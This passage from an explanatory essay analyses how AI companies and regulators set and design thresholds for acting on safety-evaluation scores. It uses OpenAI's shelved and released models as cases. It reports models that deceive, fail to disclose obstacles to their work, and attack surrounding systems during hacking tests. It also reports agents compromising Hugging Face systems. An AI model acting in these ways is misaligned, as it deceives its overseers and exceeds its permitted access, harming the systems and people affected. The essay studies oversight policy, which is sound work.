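No public leaderboard could have prompted this decision, because the model was never released to the public. Most leaderboards also measure ability, which wasn't the problem, so a more capable model that exceeds its instructions could have ranked first.

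It is harder to tell whether chance played a part. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. If a company runs 20 tests on two equally well-behaved models, the newer one will do worse on about ten of them by chance alone. The size of the differences therefore matters, but Jain's statement includes no scores.

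The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was also hard to match. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called it the company's most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best kept to its instructions and limits. In one test, agents faced extremely hard hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. When a company compares a new model with its best result so far, an equally good model will tend to look slightly worse, because the best result usually includes some luck.

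Still, the behaviour that Jain and the Journal described sounds like more than a few points lost to bad luck. If the cancellation was a false alarm, it did fairly little harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, came out on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an update.

The case is mildly encouraging about self-grading, because OpenAI shelved a release on the eve of its developer conference, when investors expected the company to go public. But it is a single case, and OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Journal had reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). When a company releases a model that a stricter company would have held back, it usually doesn't announce that it applied a lower standard.

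Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI kept the same standard for release. The GPT-6.2 report has a chapter on "blocker deception", which means a model failing to mention an obstacle to its work. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that GPT-6.2 Astra did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, though extra instructions in Codex reduced the problem. OpenAI released the model, which may well have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but without a published threshold nobody outside the company can check.

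Two companies can also reach opposite conclusions. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Both may have been right, since they had different models and safeguards.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Such assessors can catch a faulty test or an overly generous reading of its results, but they can't do much about the cost ratio behind the threshold. A firm that doesn't pay for most of the damage has a reason to set the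 threshold too high. Firms are therefore the least likely of the three institutions to learn of a danger too late, but they may still choose to act too late.

### Which rules would do better?

An institution can change the design of its rule as well as the threshold. The table shows how several designs perform on the same invented example, where a miss is treated as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

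| Design | False alarms | Misses | Cost per 100 models, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of one test, threshold 65.6 | 18% | 6% | 25 |
| Average of 16 runs, threshold 65.8 | 15% | 5% | 21 |
| Two tests, both must reach 65.6 | 3% | 11% | 23 |
| Two tests, either may reach 65.6 | 32% | 0.3% | 26 |
| Average of two tests, threshold 66.5 | 6% | 2% | 9 |
| Threshold of 60 that starts an investigation | 2.5% | 6% | 18 |

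Repeat measurements are of limited help because most of the six-point spread is real variation between models, which more runs can't reduce. The second row assumes that a single run has a standard error of three points and that half of the variance comes from randomness in the model's answers. Repeats matter more to a single developer whose model is close to the threshold.

Requiring every test to cross the threshold reduces false alarms, and requiring only one reduces misses. Averaging the scores reduces both errors, because a model far above the threshold on one test can make up for being just below it on another. The table assumes independent tests. If the scores correlate at 0.5 among safe models and among dangerous ones, the cost of the averaging rule rises from 9 to 17.

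Two public benchmarks run with the same scaffold probably share many of their errors, so combining different kinds of test is better. OpenAI did this when it tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, using public benchmarks, private benchmarks and attempts led by human experts.

**A low threshold that only starts an investigation** makes good use of a mediocre score. The last row assumes that an investigation costs a tenth as much as a false alarm and is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, regardless of the first score. The low threshold sends half of the safe models and almost all of the dangerous ones to investigators. This policy costs 18, compared with 23 for investigating every model and 25 for skipping the investigation.

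OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra followed this pattern. In August, the finding that it could not rule out a Critical level was enough for OpenAI to start more testing and slow development. The company had already stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face in a separate incident. It restarted a large training run on 28 August under new security requirements. The low threshold gave OpenAI several weeks to build stronger safeguards while it was still determining whether the model had reached the Critical level.

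**A safety margin** moves the threshold, so it can't make acting too early and acting too late both less likely. It is useful when the institution can predict the direction of an error in the score, such as the points a model loses with a standard scaffold.

**A separate threshold for standing down** prevents a decision from flipping back and forth. A model with a true score of 67 and a standard error of three points would fall below 65.6 in about 31% of retests, but below 60 in only about 1%. A rule that starts at 65.6 and ends only below 60 will therefore rarely lapse by chance. However, a safe model that reached 65.6 by luck will stay restricted for longer, so an investigation should also be able to lift the restrictions.

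**An expiry date** deals with saturation and leaked questions. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from 20% to 80% in about six months, so a threshold on a test like that should probably expire after six months unless someone renews it. The rule also has to specify what happens after that. A trigger that lapses without a replacement leaves a gap, as happened when the World Bank shelved its plans for a second pandemic bond. The rule could instead require an investigation of every new model until a replacement test is ready, which would give everyone involved a reason to finish the test.

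None of these designs shortens the delay before a score arrives. Only earlier access to results can do that. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company tests a model's alignment when it deploys the model internally, so a regulator or an outside assessor could receive the results at that stage.

### Fixed rules or judgement?

Lily Stelling and colleagues argue for explicit thresholds in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. If a company writes down how much risk it accepts, everyone can see when it later weakens the standard; otherwise, its tolerance is hidden in its choice of safeguards. The researchers also want companies to commit to pausing if their safeguards fall short, and to include safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly.

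Pressure from competitors strengthens this case, because a fixed number doesn't change when a competitor changes its standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their rivals, which could let standards fall across the industry. In 2025, for example, OpenAI adopted a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

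A numeric threshold is also easier to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own safety framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. A court could easily establish that a company released a model above a stated score, but it would struggle to decide whether the company had kept a promise to take "appropriate" steps. This gives companies a reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks, so the law may need to require numeric thresholds.

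Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, object to treating AI evaluations as technical standards. Standards normally come from consensus among experts in the field, whereas many AI evaluations come from companies that build and sell the models and also use the evaluations for marketing. Abdu and Jacobs argue that when a government adopts such an evaluation, authority shifts to AI specialists from the political process and from experts in areas like consumer protection and civil rights.

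The cost rule supports part of their argument. No measurement can determine how many false alarms one miss is worth, so a threshold that looks technical contains a political choice. But a committee that uses its judgement makes the same choice each time it meets, usually without stating it. A legislature could debate the ratio openly and write the threshold into a rule. The objection therefore applies more to tests and thresholds that companies choose for themselves than to fixed thresholds in general.

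Judgement has a clear advantage in cases that nobody foresaw. The pandemic facility had a separate "cash window", which a steering committee could use for outbreaks that didn't meet the insurance's strict criteria. *Consider inequality* notes that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have triggered the insurance, but that the facility helped fund the response to the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak. The insurance hadn't paid, so that money must have come through the committee.

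How well a fixed rule works also depends on what it measures. Stanford HAI distinguishes a criterion, which a test can measure directly, from a construct such as intelligence, which it can't. A rule can refer to a criterion, such as a model breaking into a particular network in three of ten attempts, without much interpretation. If the rule refers to a construct, somebody has to judge whether the evidence supports a claim such as "the model is as capable as a skilled attacker".

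Institutions could sensibly let a fixed threshold trigger steps that are easy to take and reverse, such as an investigation, tighter security or a report to the regulator. People could then decide on more disruptive steps, such as cancelling a release, and publish their reasons. Institutions could also let a committee act on a model below the threshold but require an outsider's agreement before it excuses one above. This would produce more false alarms and fewer misses, which is worthwhile as long as a miss does several times as much harm as a false alarm.
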